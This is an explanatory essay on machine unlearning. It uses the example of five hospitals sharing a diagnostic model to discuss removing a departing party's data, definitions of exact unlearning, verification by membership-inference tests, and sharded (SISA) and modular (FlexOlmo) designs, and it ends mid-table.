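# Machine unlearning as a right to leave: can a departing party's data be removed from a shared AI model, and can the removal be verified?

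## Shared training arrangements and what a model keeps from each party's data

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to remove the effect of particular training data from a trained model. Much of the early research concerned individuals who wanted their own records removed. A larger version of the problem arises when several organisations train a model together and one of them later leaves.

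Suppose five hospitals, A to E, each contribute 20,000 patient records to a shared model that suggests diagnoses. Two years later hospital E, the leaving party, withdraws and asks for its data to be removed. The operator, who trains, holds and serves the model, might be a company, a university or one of the hospitals. E's 20,000 records are the forget set, and the 80,000 records from A to D are the retain set.

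A patient who had a scan at E and surgery at A has records in both the forget set and the data to be kept. Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning*, point out that parties to shared training often hold overlapping data. The contents of the forget set therefore depend on why E is leaving. If the patient has withdrawn consent altogether, A's records of that patient arguably have to be removed too. If E's contract has simply run out, A's records stay.

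### Why a party leaves

The best documented departures are those of individuals. UK Biobank is a British research resource that holds genetic and medical data on half a million volunteers. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) open *Making AI Forget You* with an email notifying one of them that some participants had withdrawn and that researchers could no longer use their data. By then researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on UK Biobank data, and the paper asks what should happen to models like these.

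UK Biobank participants can withdraw in three ways. The fullest, "no further use", ends with the destruction of their information and samples. About 2,000 people have withdrawn fully since recruitment, according to UK Biobank's (2026) oversight report. The report followed an incident in April 2026, when sellers on a Chinese marketplace offered de-identified participant records. By 22 May, the incident had led 276 people to ask to withdraw, and 158 of them had confirmed.

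These numbers are small compared with half a million, whereas E is withdrawing a fifth of the training data. Ginart and colleagues proved a limit on the expected running time of one of their deletion algorithms, and that limit grows with the square of the number of records deleted. A technique that works well for occasional individual requests may therefore not help when a whole hospital leaves.

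Contracts are another reason to remove data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) write in *FLEXOLMO* that hospitals and financial firms may need to take data out of a model after training, for example when data usage rights expire.

A party may also object when data it supplied for one purpose is used for another. Foresight, a model that predicts future health outcomes, was trained on de-identified National Health Service (NHS) data from 57 million people in England, including family doctors' records that the NHS had collected for Covid research. In June 2025 the Royal College of General Practitioners raised the concern that this went beyond the data's permitted scope (RCGP, 2025), and a joint committee of doctors' bodies called for a pause. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* reports that NHS England then paused development. The pause stopped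 further work but did not remove what the model had already learned from those records.

Some programmes tell people in advance that withdrawal has limits. Our Future Health's *How can I leave the programme?* says the programme will destroy the data and samples of anyone who withdraws fully, except what it must keep for purposes such as auditing. It also says the programme cannot remove them from research that has already started, or from datasets prepared for release before the withdrawal.

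### Three ways to train together

In the simplest arrangement, pooling, every hospital sends a copy of its records to the operator, who trains the model on all of them. Epic Cosmos works this way. As of August 2025, it linked health records from 310 healthcare organisations in four countries, according to *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), which describes models trained on those records. Once E has sent its records to such a pool, it depends on the operator to delete them.

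In federated training, each hospital keeps its patients' records and trains its own copy of the model on them. It then sends the resulting weights, or the changes to them, to a central server, which averages what it receives and sends the result back for another round. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, tested this on 122,251 intensive-care stays from three American health systems. Federated training performed nearly as well as training on pooled data, and most of the gain came within five to ten rounds.

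Their results also bear on how much a departure would reduce model performance. They scored each model by how often it ranked a patient who went on to have some outcome, such as needing a ventilator, above one who did not; guessing scores 0.5. In their longer training runs, models trained on one system's data alone averaged 0.810 when tested on that system's patients, and pooling data from all three systems raised that only to 0.816. Locally trained models became competitive with federated ones after roughly 3,000 training examples. Hospital E, with 20,000 records, might therefore lose little performance by training alone, and hospitals A to D might lose little without its data. However, three intensive-care datasets are thin evidence for diagnostic models in general, and the results might differ for a hospital with unusual patients.

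The remaining option keeps each party's contribution in a separate module. FlexOlmo, a language model built by Shi and colleagues, starts from a public model that every data owner can copy. Each owner trains one new module on its own data and keeps the public parts frozen, so that modules trained independently can still work together. The operator then joins the modules and adds a router, a component that decides which modules handle each fragment of text. The router has one entry per module, and each owner trains its own entry without seeing anyone else's data. To remove E, the operator drops E's module and router entry, and no other module needs retraining.

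On 31 tasks, the joined model improved on the public one by an average of 41 per cent in relative terms. Shi and colleagues tested the design on text, using seven datasets as stand-ins for data that owners would keep closed, so a diagnostic model built this way would still need to be tested. The hospitals would also have to choose this design before training, because pooled and federated training both produce a single set of weights shaped by all five hospitals, and E's contribution is very hard to separate out later.

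### What training does to the weights

A model of this kind consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce a prediction. Burkhart and colleagues trained a model with 76.9 million weights, far fewer than a large language model has. The weights start out random. Training requires a loss, a number that is high when the model's prediction is bad. In the data Burkhart and colleagues used, each hospital stay is a sequence of coded events (a lab order, a transfer, a dose), and the model predicts the next one.

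For every weight, the gradient gives the direction and the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Training nudges all the weights the way that lowers the loss. Doing this sum over 100,000 records for every nudge would be slow, so the operator uses a minibatch, a small random handful of records, say 100 at a time:

new weights = old weights − step size × average gradient over the minibatch

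At 100 records per minibatch, one pass through the five hospitals' data takes 1,000 such updates, and the operator may make several passes. During training, the operator saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, so that a crashed run can resume.

On average, 20 records in each minibatch come from E. The chance that a minibatch contains none of them is about two in ten billion, so E's records directly affect practically every update. They also affect the other parties' gradients, because the gradient for one of A's records depends on the current weights, which E's records have been changing since the first step. Even an operator who had logged every gradient from E's records could not remove E's influence by subtracting them at the end, because the gradients from A to D would still have been computed on weights that E's records had changed.

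Unlike a neural network, a much simpler model can have a formula for removing one hospital's contribution. Suppose the model's only weight is the average potassium level across all patients, and five hospitals each contribute the same number of patients. Hospitals A to D average 4.0 and E averages 4.5, so the stored number is 4.1. Deleting E's files doesn't change that number, but the operator can remove E's contribution with arithmetic: (5 × 4.1 − 4.5) ÷ 4 = 4.0. Ginart and colleagues list linear calculations like this one among the cases where fast deletion is possible.

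Deleting the files does not change the larger model either. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) describes the weights as a compressed representation of the training data, which stays the same after a person's records are erased unless the operator retrains the model. Some records can still be recovered from this compressed form. The report cites the recovery of accurate addresses and phone numbers from GPT-2, an early language model. UK Biobank's oversight committee sees "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participant data into reproducing it. The committee cites no case of this, but it wants a faster review of the risk.

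How much the weights retain from E's data depends a good deal on who E's patients are. Su, Liu and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Why patient data cannot be easily forgotten?*, worked with heart scans and proposed that a patient's data are either common, resembling those of other patients, or a rare edge case. If E treats the same mix of patients as A to D, the model would have learned most of the same things from the retain set alone. If E runs the only clinic for some rare disorder, nearly all of the model's ability to handle that disorder came from E's records. Removal matters most in this second case, but it is also where the remaining hospitals lose the most.

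### Where E's data can persist

The weights are only one place to look. Deletion has to reach copies, caches and derived data products, as *Memory Undone* (2026) notes, and most large data systems grew up to accumulate data rather than erase them. For the five hospitals the places are these:

| Place | What it can hold from E |
|---|---|
| Files | E's records, on the operator's servers and on any machine to which someone copied them |
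| Backups and caches | Older snapshots of the files, and versions converted for training |
| Logs | Record identifiers, error messages that quote a record, and in federated training the updates that E sent |
| Checkpoints | Weights from earlier in the run, which E's records had already begun to move |
| Deployed weights | The finished model, at the operator and at every hospital that runs a copy |
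| Derived models | Anything that A to D or outsiders built from the shared model |

Derived models are probably the easiest to overlook. Hospital A might fine-tune the shared model by training it further on data from A's own patients, or merge its weights with those of another model. A software firm might distil the shared model by training a smaller one to imitate its answers. Some of what the shared model learned from E's records can pass into the smaller model, even though the firm never handles those records. Separate modules don't solve the problem of copies either. If A downloaded the joined model last year, E's module is still on A's server after the operator has removed it from the shared model.

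Even the deletion of ordinary files is hard to confirm. UK Biobank let about 1,500 institutions download participant data before it moved researchers onto a central platform, and about 700 institutions whose agreements have since expired have not confirmed that they deleted their copies. Control is tighter on the platform. According to UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP*, the company running the platform has enforced withdrawals since April 2026 by blocking researchers' access to the affected files and database until they complete an update. These steps apply to stored data and do not alter a model that a researcher trained before the participant withdrew.

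Wiping everything has a drawback for E too. Nguyen and colleagues list checkpoints and logs among the materials an outsider can use to check an unlearning procedure or the operator can use to reverse it. If the operator destroys them all the day E leaves, E loses much of the evidence it might later want to inspect.

### What a test can report

medConfidential, a British campaign group for the privacy of medical records, complains in medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) of large health models that embed patient data "in a way no one can check". That is a campaigner's phrasing, and it goes too far, since there are ways of checking. They are just much less direct than looking in a folder. Nobody can read E's records off a list of 76.9 million numbers, so E has to rely on a statistical test, a rule fixed in advance that turns measurements into a yes or a no.

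E might run the model on 500 records it contributed and 500 similar ones from patients who arrived after training ended. If the predictions are better on the contributed records by more than an agreed margin, the test is positive for leftover data. This is a form of membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data.

Such a test can report leftover data where there is none, or miss data that was used. Suppose an auditor could train 1,000 models without E's data and another 1,000 with it. If the test reports leftover data in 50 of the models trained without E's data, its false positive rate is 5 per cent. If it reports leftover data in 600 of the models trained with it, its power is 60 per cent. A smaller margin raises both the power and the false positive rate, and a larger one lowers both. The two groups of patients must also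 be comparable. If E changed how it codes diagnoses between them, the difference in codes may produce a positive result even when the model retains nothing from E's data.

A clean result is weak evidence of removal when the test has low power. If the false positive rate is 5 per cent and the power is 8 per cent, the test comes back clean for 95 per cent of models without E's data and 92 per cent of models with it, so a clean result barely helps E distinguish between the two. A low false positive rate protects the operator from false accusations. At 5 per cent, a test applied separately to each of E's 20,000 records would flag about 1,000 of them even in a model that had never used any.

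## What counts as removing data from a model

A test for leftover data needs a standard for what the model would look like if none were left. That standard depends on which of four things hospital E means by "remove our data."

- Deleting stored copies. The operator erases E's files, along with the backups and caches made from them.
- Removing influence. The operator changes or replaces the weights so that they no longer depend on E's records having been in the training data.
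- Removing information. Nobody can learn from the model what E's records stated, whatever source the model learned it from.
- Suppression. The operator stops the model from showing the information, although the weights may still hold it.

Doing one of these does not accomplish the others. Erasing files does not change a model's weights, so Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, say the provider must erase the data, modify any model trained on it, and convince the user that it has done both.

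Suppression can work against deletion. A filter that blocks the names of E's patients needs a list of those names, so the operator has to keep some of the data that E wanted erased. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, mention an older case of the same problem. Facebook asked people to upload intimate images that others were sharing without their consent, so that it could recognise them and take them down.

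### Exact unlearning

Most formal work concerns influence. Write Train(D) for the model that the operator's training procedure produces from a dataset D. Let D be the records of all five hospitals, F the forget set and R the retain set. A removal procedure, Unlearn, takes the trained model and F and returns a new model. It achieves exact unlearning if, for every D and every F within it,

Unlearn(Train(D), F) has the same probability distribution as Train(R).

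Ginart and colleagues gave an early version of this definition for single records. Their version allows the operator to store extra material during training, such as partial calculations, so that later deletions require less computation.

The definition compares distributions because training is random. The starting weights and minibatches are random, and processors working in parallel may finish in a different order each time, so two runs on the same retain set end with different weights. If E insisted on the exact weights of one retrained model, an operator who honestly retrained a second time would fail to match them. Computing the average potassium level from the first section involves no randomness, so its distribution is a single number, 4.0.

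Suppose that retraining on R ends with weights X in 70 per cent of runs and weights Y in the other 30 per cent. Exact unlearning must produce X and Y in the same proportions. An operator who always returns X fails, even though retraining could have produced X. The proportions matter because the choice between X and Y can reveal information about the deleted data. If the operator returned X whenever E had treated a particular patient and Y otherwise, either model could have come from retraining, but the choice would still reveal a fact about E's records.

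Exactness is thus a property of a procedure, not of a single finished model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) gives another argument for this view by showing that different datasets can lead to the same weights.

Because exact unlearning is so demanding, many researchers accept a procedure whose results are provably close to the retrained reference. But closeness alone is not always enough. Some definitions compare the procedure's output after a deletion with its output on a model that never had the data, so a procedure that ignored its inputs and always returned the same useless model would satisfy them. The information available to the procedure also matters. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) shows that unlearning is not always possible for procedures that receive only the trained model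 and the forget set.

### Five hard cases

The table covers the case where the operator has deleted E's files, retrained the shared model from scratch on the retain set with the same settings as before, and added no filter.

| Case | Copies deleted? | Influence removed? | Information gone? | Model stops showing it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A holds a duplicate of E's record | E's copy only | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
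| A public article states the same fact | E's files only | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| E's data guided the choice of model size or stopping time | Yes | Not entirely | Nearly all | Usually |
| A firm distilled a smaller model before E left | Yes | In the shared model only | Not in the smaller model | Not in the smaller model |
| The record never changed the weights measurably | Yes | Yes, and almost so before retraining | No, if similar records remain | Not necessarily |

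### Duplicates and shared facts

When a patient moves from E to A, A may import the whole record. If E leaves because its contract has ended, A's copy stays in the retain set, so the retrained reference can still learn everything E's copy contained.

Thudi and colleagues use a Lego castle to ask whether the operator then needs to change the weights at all. Two friends have lent the builder identical blocks, and only one of the blocks is in the castle. The puzzle is whether the builder may return the spare when the owner of the used block wants it back. For exact unlearning, the answer depends on how the operator prepared the data. If the operator dropped duplicates before training, the model saw the record once and would have seen it once without E too, so this record gives no reason to change the weights. If the operator trained on both copies, the model saw the record twice as often as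 the retrained reference would, and the weights have to change.

A model can still predict a deleted record from similar records that remain, even if none is identical. In *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) built artificial datasets containing 90 families of related records, deleted one family member and retrained. The median squared error on the deleted record was 0.326 times the original model's ordinary test error when no relatives remained, and 0.041 times, about an eighth as much, when one did. They call the error on a deleted record after retraining the deletion floor. An operator who pushes the error well above that floor, perhaps to make the forgetting look thorough, makes the model less like one retrained without the record.

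Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, think this shows that retraining is too weak a standard. Their training data contained small images of digits, clothes and everyday objects, plus altered versions of some of them. They deleted an original, retrained from scratch, and tried to reconstruct the deleted image from the new model. The reconstruction still closely resembled the deleted image if altered versions of it had stayed in the training data, but not if there had been none. They conclude that unlearning should remove a sample's complete influence, including what it shares with similar samples, and suggest also deleting the most similar retained samples.

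The experiment is convincing about what a model can retain, but less convincing about what E is owed, because the altered images were made from the deleted ones. If the operator had made artificial variants of E's scans in the same way, those variants would belong in the forget set. But the records of A's own patients would have been in the training data even if E had never joined, and deleting them because they resemble E's would take data from A to satisfy E.

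Facts in public sources raise a similar difficulty. Suppose E published a case report on a patient with a rare disorder, and the operator also trained on medical journals. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that if the retain set contains the information, both the retrained reference and a correctly unlearned model should be able to use it. E might object that the report exists only because of E's records and so should be removed too. The definition takes the forget set as given, so the parties have to decide whether that set includes material written from E's data.

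### Choices that E's data shaped

Before the final training run, the operator may have tried eight model sizes and kept the one that did best on a sample of patients from all five hospitals. It may also have stopped training when the error on that sample began to rise. If E's patients were in the sample, their data influenced the operator's choice of model.

Retraining does not normally undo the influence of E's patients on the chosen model size. Bourtoule and colleagues describe retraining without the deleted data while keeping all other settings the same, and Yoon and colleagues likewise recommend a reference model with matched settings. Under that reading, the operator meets the definition even though this influence remains. If E's records were used only to compare model sizes and never entered a training minibatch, they may not even count as part of the forget set.

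The remedy is to treat the selection as part of Train. The operator would then repeat the comparison of model sizes without E's patients before retraining. That could take several training runs and often adds little secrecy, since a choice among eight sizes can reveal at most three bits about E's data.

Data preparation can also retain some of E's influence. Operators often rescale each measurement by subtracting its average across the training set. If the operator retrains on A to D but keeps subtracting the old potassium average of 4.1, the system still uses a number that E's data helped set. In their study of crystal structures, Polat and colleagues refitted the weights after each deletion but left the rescaling fixed, and they state that the deleted record's contribution to the rescaling survived. E should therefore ask which steps the operator repeated, as well as whether it retrained.

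### Models distilled before E left

Suppose a software firm distilled a smaller model from the shared one last year. The smaller model's training data consists of questions and the shared model's answers, with no records from E, so if we apply the definition to that model alone, there is nothing to remove.

This answer is too easy. Yoon and colleagues discuss a developer that trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to unlearn it. They argue that what matters is whether the material gave the model a general ability it would otherwise lack, not whether the model can repeat particular solutions. Similarly, the firm's model might be able to diagnose a disorder that only E's patients had because the shared model could.

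The definition can cover this case if Train includes training the shared model, collecting its answers and training the smaller model on them. The right reference is then a smaller model distilled from the retrained shared model. Producing it would require the firm's cooperation, and E may have no agreement with the firm.

The timing of distillation also matters. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers suppressed unwanted abilities in language models, distilled some of the suppressed models into new ones, and then tried to restore those abilities with further training. The distilled models resisted this much better than models that had only been suppressed, and in some cases they relearned about as slowly as models trained without the unwanted data. This is probably because distillation copies a model's visible behavior and leaves out much of what has been suppressed.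 If a firm distilled the shared model before the influence of E's data was suppressed, the new model would have no such protection.

### Records with no measurable effect

Many of E's 20,000 records may have made no visible difference. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use an existing measure called the memorisation score:

score = chance of a correct prediction when the record is in the training data − chance when it is not

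Both chances are averages over the randomness of training. A routine case of pneumonia might score 0.96 − 0.95 = 0.01, because the model learns the same thing from thousands of similar patients. An unusual case might score 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. Triantafillou and colleagues say that if every record in a forget set has a very low score, the operator can leave the model as it is, since it already approximates the retrained reference.

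Trying harder to remove data can damage the model. *Confess What You Know* (2026) tested an extreme case, in which the removal request to a language model included data the model had never seen. The method adjusted the weights to raise the loss on everything in the request. The unseen data contributed little to the intended forgetting and caused most of the harm to performance on the data to be kept.

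E has two reasons not to accept "no effect" too quickly. Bourtoule and colleagues insist that forgetting means a contribution of zero, and an effect too small to measure may not be zero. More importantly, scores for single records can mislead when a whole hospital leaves. If E treated all 200 patients with some rare disorder, each record might score close to zero because the model could still learn from the other 199. Removing all 200 could leave the model unable to recognise the disorder. The operator would therefore have to estimate the effect of E's records together.

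Accurate prediction after deletion also does not show that a record had no influence. Polat and colleagues fitted models to the crystal data using two methods. For more than half of the deletion requests, the method with the smaller error after retraining was also the one where deletion changed the prediction more.

### Why removal may not change what a model shows

Bogen and colleagues generalize from cases like the duplicate and the article to generative models, which produce text or images. They conclude that unlearning alone cannot deliver what lawmakers and requesters often want from it.

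To remove data from a model, an operator can train a new model without the specified items or use a method that imitates this retraining. Nobody can find a record in the weights and delete it as they could in a database. Both methods apply to identifiable pieces of data, not to a pattern the model has learned from many of them.

The next premise is that models generalise. A model that has never seen a certain phone number can still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. A model can also combine what it learned from other people's data with what a user types. If someone enters the age, address and symptoms of one of E's patients, a model trained only on similar patients at A to D might correctly infer that patient's illness. Bogen and colleagues also point to CommonCanvas, an image generator trained on openly licensed pictures, which can draw a recognisable Mickey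 Mouse. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of the character, but it did include people's own photographs showing him.

People who ask for data to be removed often want to prevent certain outputs. A patient doesn't want the model to reveal a diagnosis, and a film studio doesn't want it to draw a character. To prevent these outputs by removing data, someone has to work out which training data to leave out. If they remove only the official pictures of Spiderman, the model could still learn the character from photographs of children in costumes, but removing everything about spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would ruin the model for other purposes.

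Suppression acts on outputs directly, but Bogen and colleagues deny that it fully solves the problem. Filters make mistakes, the weights may still hold the data, and filters can't control how people use an answer that looks harmless. They recommend that courts and regulators ask for reasonable efforts suited to a particular goal, rather than expect unlearning to guarantee it.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The premise about what people want is the weakest for hospital E, because it depends on why E is leaving. Bogen and colleagues accept that if the complaint is lack of consent, suppression may be irrelevant, and inferences drawn from properly obtained data may be acceptable. E can also define its forget set much more easily than a studio can define one for Spiderman, since the operator presumably knows which records came from E. The argument is strongest if E wants to keep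 its patients' conditions secret, because retraining cannot guarantee that.

### Whether equality with retraining is enough

Yoon and colleagues accept that a retrained model may still give the answer that a requester hoped to block, but they regard this as a separate problem. In their view, unlearning is a claim about the influence of a particular dataset, not a guarantee about the model's outputs. Someone who wants to stop the model from stating a fact it learned from permitted data is asking for a policy on outputs, and the operator should describe and test it as one.

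This is a position on terminology, and Yoon and colleagues do not say which goal is preferable, but there is also a fairness argument for it. E controls its own records but has no claim on what the model learns from A to D's patients. Once the model is what it would have been without E, any further removal E demands would disadvantage the other hospitals. Triantafillou and colleagues similarly call removing the effect of particular records "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. If E wanted the model to be unable to diagnose a disorder, the reference would have to exclude A to D's patients with that disorder too.

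Under this standard, the operator must also remove any ability that the model gained from E's records and that the retrained reference lacks, however useful it is. Yoon and colleagues even accept that a model may start to give plausible but wrong answers because the evidence for the right ones is gone. In a diagnostic model, such answers could harm patients, so A to D may need to warn doctors about conditions that the model no longer handles well.

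For a hospital, E, whose contract has run out, the fairness argument seems right about the shared model. But it doesn't justify overlooking a distilled model or a selection step that the operator didn't repeat, because both would be different if E had never taken part. A patient who fears exposure may also reasonably want protection from inference, even though that is a request about outputs.

Matching a retrained model may also fail to protect the hospitals that stay. Ginart and colleagues note that a system that published its entire dataset could still support exact deletion by republishing it without the deleted record. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that, for some tasks, any definition of unlearning that perfect retraining satisfies allows an attacker who controls a few of the parties to reconstruct nearly all of the training data.

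A departure can leak other people's data. Suppose a model reports the median of five potassium readings. Three are real (3.8, 4.0 and 4.3), and an attacker has contributed two invented ones (9.0 and 9.1). The median is 4.3. The attacker withdraws both readings, the operator retrains perfectly, and the median becomes 4.0. The attacker now knows the exact readings of two patients whose data is still in the model.

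## Exact removal by retraining, sharding and separable modules

The simplest exact unlearning method is to discard the shared model and train a new one on the retain set. The operator needs the 80,000 remaining records, the original training code and enough computing power. Retraining may be too expensive, depending on the size of the model.

### What retraining costs

Cost is a strong objection to retraining the largest language models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released, such as GPT-4.5. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses the database of the research group Epoch AI to chart the cost of the most expensive single run to date. By July 2026 the record was hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's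 run in 2023. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

Smaller models are far cheaper to retrain. FlexOlmo, the modular language model from the first section, starts from a public model with 7 billion weights, which Shi and colleagues trained on 512 H100 chips in three days, or about 37,000 chip-hours. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for the closely related H800 chip, the run would cost roughly $55,000 to $110,000. Burkhart and colleagues' diagnostic model is about ninety times smaller still. If the five hospitals' model is that size, the operator can probably afford to retrain it when E leaves, and E should be sceptical if the operator says it can't.

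The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. At OpenAI it made up about 10 per cent of 2024 spending on computing for research and development, and Denain and Wu put the share at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. Choosing the model size again without E's data would mean paying again for some of those experiments, but rarely all of them, since most don't depend on one hospital's records.

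Retraining is also harder to justify when requests keep arriving. Patients of A to D may withdraw one at a time, and retraining the whole model for each one would be wasteful even if the model is small.

### Sharding and slicing

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed arranging the original training so that the operator has less to repeat later. They call the method SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. With the five hospitals' 100,000 records it could work like this:

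1. The operator splits the records at random into 20 shards of 5,000, and puts each record in only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The 20 models never exchange gradients or weights.
3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices of, say, 1,000 records. It trains on the first slice and saves a checkpoint, continues on the first two slices and saves another, and goes on until the model has trained on all five.
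4. When a doctor enters a new patient, all 20 models predict a diagnosis and the most common answer wins.

Suppose a patient withdraws, and their record is in the fourth slice of shard 7. The other 19 models were trained without the record, so they stay as they are. For shard 7, the operator deletes every checkpoint that the record influenced, which means all those from the fourth slice onwards. The operator then loads the checkpoint saved after the third slice and repeats the last two stages of training without the record.

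Slicing saves only a modest amount of retraining. If every stage makes the same number of passes over its data, the five stages take 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units of work. Removing a record from the last slice requires 5 units, and removing one from the first slice requires all 15. The average over the five slices is 11, a saving of about a quarter. Bourtoule and colleagues show that the average saving for a single request approaches only a third as the number of slices grows. In their experiments slicing did not reduce accuracy, provided that they adjusted the number of passes, so its main drawback is the storage needed for checkpoints.

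Most of the benefit therefore comes from the shards, and it disappears quickly as requests accumulate. If K randomly chosen people withdraw together from N records in S shards, the operator expects to retrain on about

N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

records. The expression in the outer brackets is the chance that a given shard contains at least one of the withdrawn records. For the hospitals, with N = 100,000 and S = 20, the formula gives these figures:

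| Records withdrawn | Shards affected, on average | Records to retrain on | Saving over full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4,999 | 95% |
| 20 | 12.8 | about 64,100 | 36% |
| 60 | 19.1 | about 95,300 | 5% |
| 20,000 (all of E) | 20 | 80,000 | None |

Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that SISA stopped saving time once requests exceeded about three times the number of shards. They considered this acceptable because they expected requests from individuals, which they cited evidence to show cover about one in a million records in practice. E, however, is withdrawing one in five. Each random shard contains about 1,000 of E's records, so every shard has to be retrained. Some of those records are almost certainly in each shard's first slice, so the checkpoints don't help.

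### Giving each hospital its own shards

The operator can avoid this by sorting the records by hospital before sharding them. Each hospital's 20,000 records then fill exactly four shards. When E leaves, the operator deletes E's four models and their checkpoints, and the remaining 16 continue to vote without any retraining. If a single patient of hospital A withdraws later, the operator has to retrain only one of A's four models.

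Whether this counts as exact depends on how the operator defined its training procedure. If the rule was four shards per hospital, retraining on A to D alone would also give 16 models, so deletion produces the same distribution of models as retraining. Under a rule of always using 20 shards, retraining would give 20 models trained on 4,000 records each, which the 16 remaining models would not match. The operator should therefore set the number of shards per hospital from the start. It should also rescale measurements separately within each shard, so that no shared average carries E's data into the other models.

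The exact guarantee also has a condition. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) states it for SISA only when requests are non-adaptive, meaning that they don't depend on the trained models. *Machine Unlearning*, the paper that introduced SISA, does not consider people who look at the models before deciding what to withdraw. For example, E might leave only because B's models, through randomness in training, misdiagnose one of E's patients. The operator keeps B's models, so anyone who knows why E left can learn something about that patient by studying them. Fresh retraining would have given B new models with no connection to E's reason for leaving. The leak in this example is tiny, and *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* describes a variant of SISA, with shards drawn independently of one another, that keeps a deletion guarantee when requests are adaptive.

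Bourtoule and colleagues tried something close to sharding by party. They divided users among three hypothetical countries with low but different probabilities of withdrawal, and put the records most likely to be withdrawn in fewer and smaller shards. This reduced the expected amount of retraining, but accuracy was 94.4 per cent, compared with 95.7 per cent with random shards. The data were photographs of house numbers. Real hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and coding habits, so a model trained on one hospital's records might do considerably worse on another's.

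### What sharding does to accuracy

Even random shards reduce accuracy, because each model learns from less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues' models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on two simple tasks, classifying shopping records and reading house numbers. Handling 8 removal requests on the shopping data took about a fifth as long as full retraining, and handling 18 on the house numbers took about two fifths as long. With more than 20 shards, the loss on simple tasks exceeded five points.

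The loss of accuracy was much larger on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A single model included the right label among its five best guesses 92.87 per cent of the time, and SISA with majority voting scored on average 16.14 percentage points lower. Averaging the models' predicted probabilities instead of counting votes reduced the gap to 11.77 points. Accuracy seems to fall mainly because each shard contains too few examples of each category.

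A diagnostic model has this problem with rare disorders. If 200 patients in the dataset have a disorder and the data is split at random into 20 shards, each shard contains about ten of them, which may be too few to learn from. If all 200 were treated at E and the operator shards by hospital, each of E's four models is trained on 50 of them, but the other 16 models are trained on none and can outvote E's four. Hospitals A to D would then benefit little from E's speciality, even while E was still a member. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting votes might help if E's models are confident and the others are not.

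Public data can make up some of the lost accuracy. When Bourtoule and colleagues trained ten shards on a smaller set of images, starting from a model already trained on ImageNet, the gap shrank to less than one point on the five-guess measure and about four points on the single best guess. The hospitals could start every shard from a public medical model. As long as none of E's data had gone into that model, nobody would need to retrain it when E left.

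*Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) extends SISA to remove a whole category of training data, which would otherwise require retraining the entire network. Removing a category is closer to E's departure than removing one record is, because an operator can decide in advance which shards will hold a category's data, as it can with a hospital's.

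All of this assumes an honest operator. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest that the operator could publish its code and let authorities audit it. Such an audit would show that the procedure is sound, but E would need other evidence that the operator had run it.

### How FlexOlmo separates owners

A trained component that learned which models to rely on for which patients could fix the voting problem. Bourtoule and colleagues considered adding one to SISA, but decided that the modest gain in accuracy wasn't worth having to retrain the component whenever someone withdrew data it had learned from. FlexOlmo uses such a component, the router, which is designed to be separable as well.

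FlexOlmo splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feedforward part, which then processes each token separately. FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has several alternative feedforward parts, called experts. Each owner's module supplies one expert to each layer.

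To contribute, hospital E downloads the public model and makes two copies of its feedforward parts. It freezes one copy, along with the attention parts, and trains the other on its own records. The frozen copy is the anchor that lets separately trained experts work together. In a small-scale version with four datasets, Shi and colleagues measured an average score of 46.7 with this anchored training and 38.8 without it.

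In each layer, the router's entry for E is a row of 4,096 numbers, and the representation x of the current token has the same length. The router multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

score of E's expert = (E's row · x) + E's offset

The final model runs the four highest-scoring experts and adds their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores. E's row starts as an average of numerical summaries of 1,000 of E's documents, and E then adjusts it while training its expert. The public row stays frozen throughout. Because E's row was trained against only the public row, and not A's or B's, each owner's score also includes a negative offset, so that the router chooses a private expert only for tokens that clearly suit it.

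To join their work, the five hospitals put their experts side by side and stack their five private rows under the public one. If they have done nothing else to the joined model, deleting E's expert and row is exact removal, because no remaining weight ever depended on E's records.

### What the separation costs

Shi and colleagues compared several ways of combining the same four datasets (public text, mathematics, educational text and code) on 24 tasks:

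| Model | Average score | Separate part for each owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | No private data |
| Separate models with averaged outputs | 43.4 | Yes |
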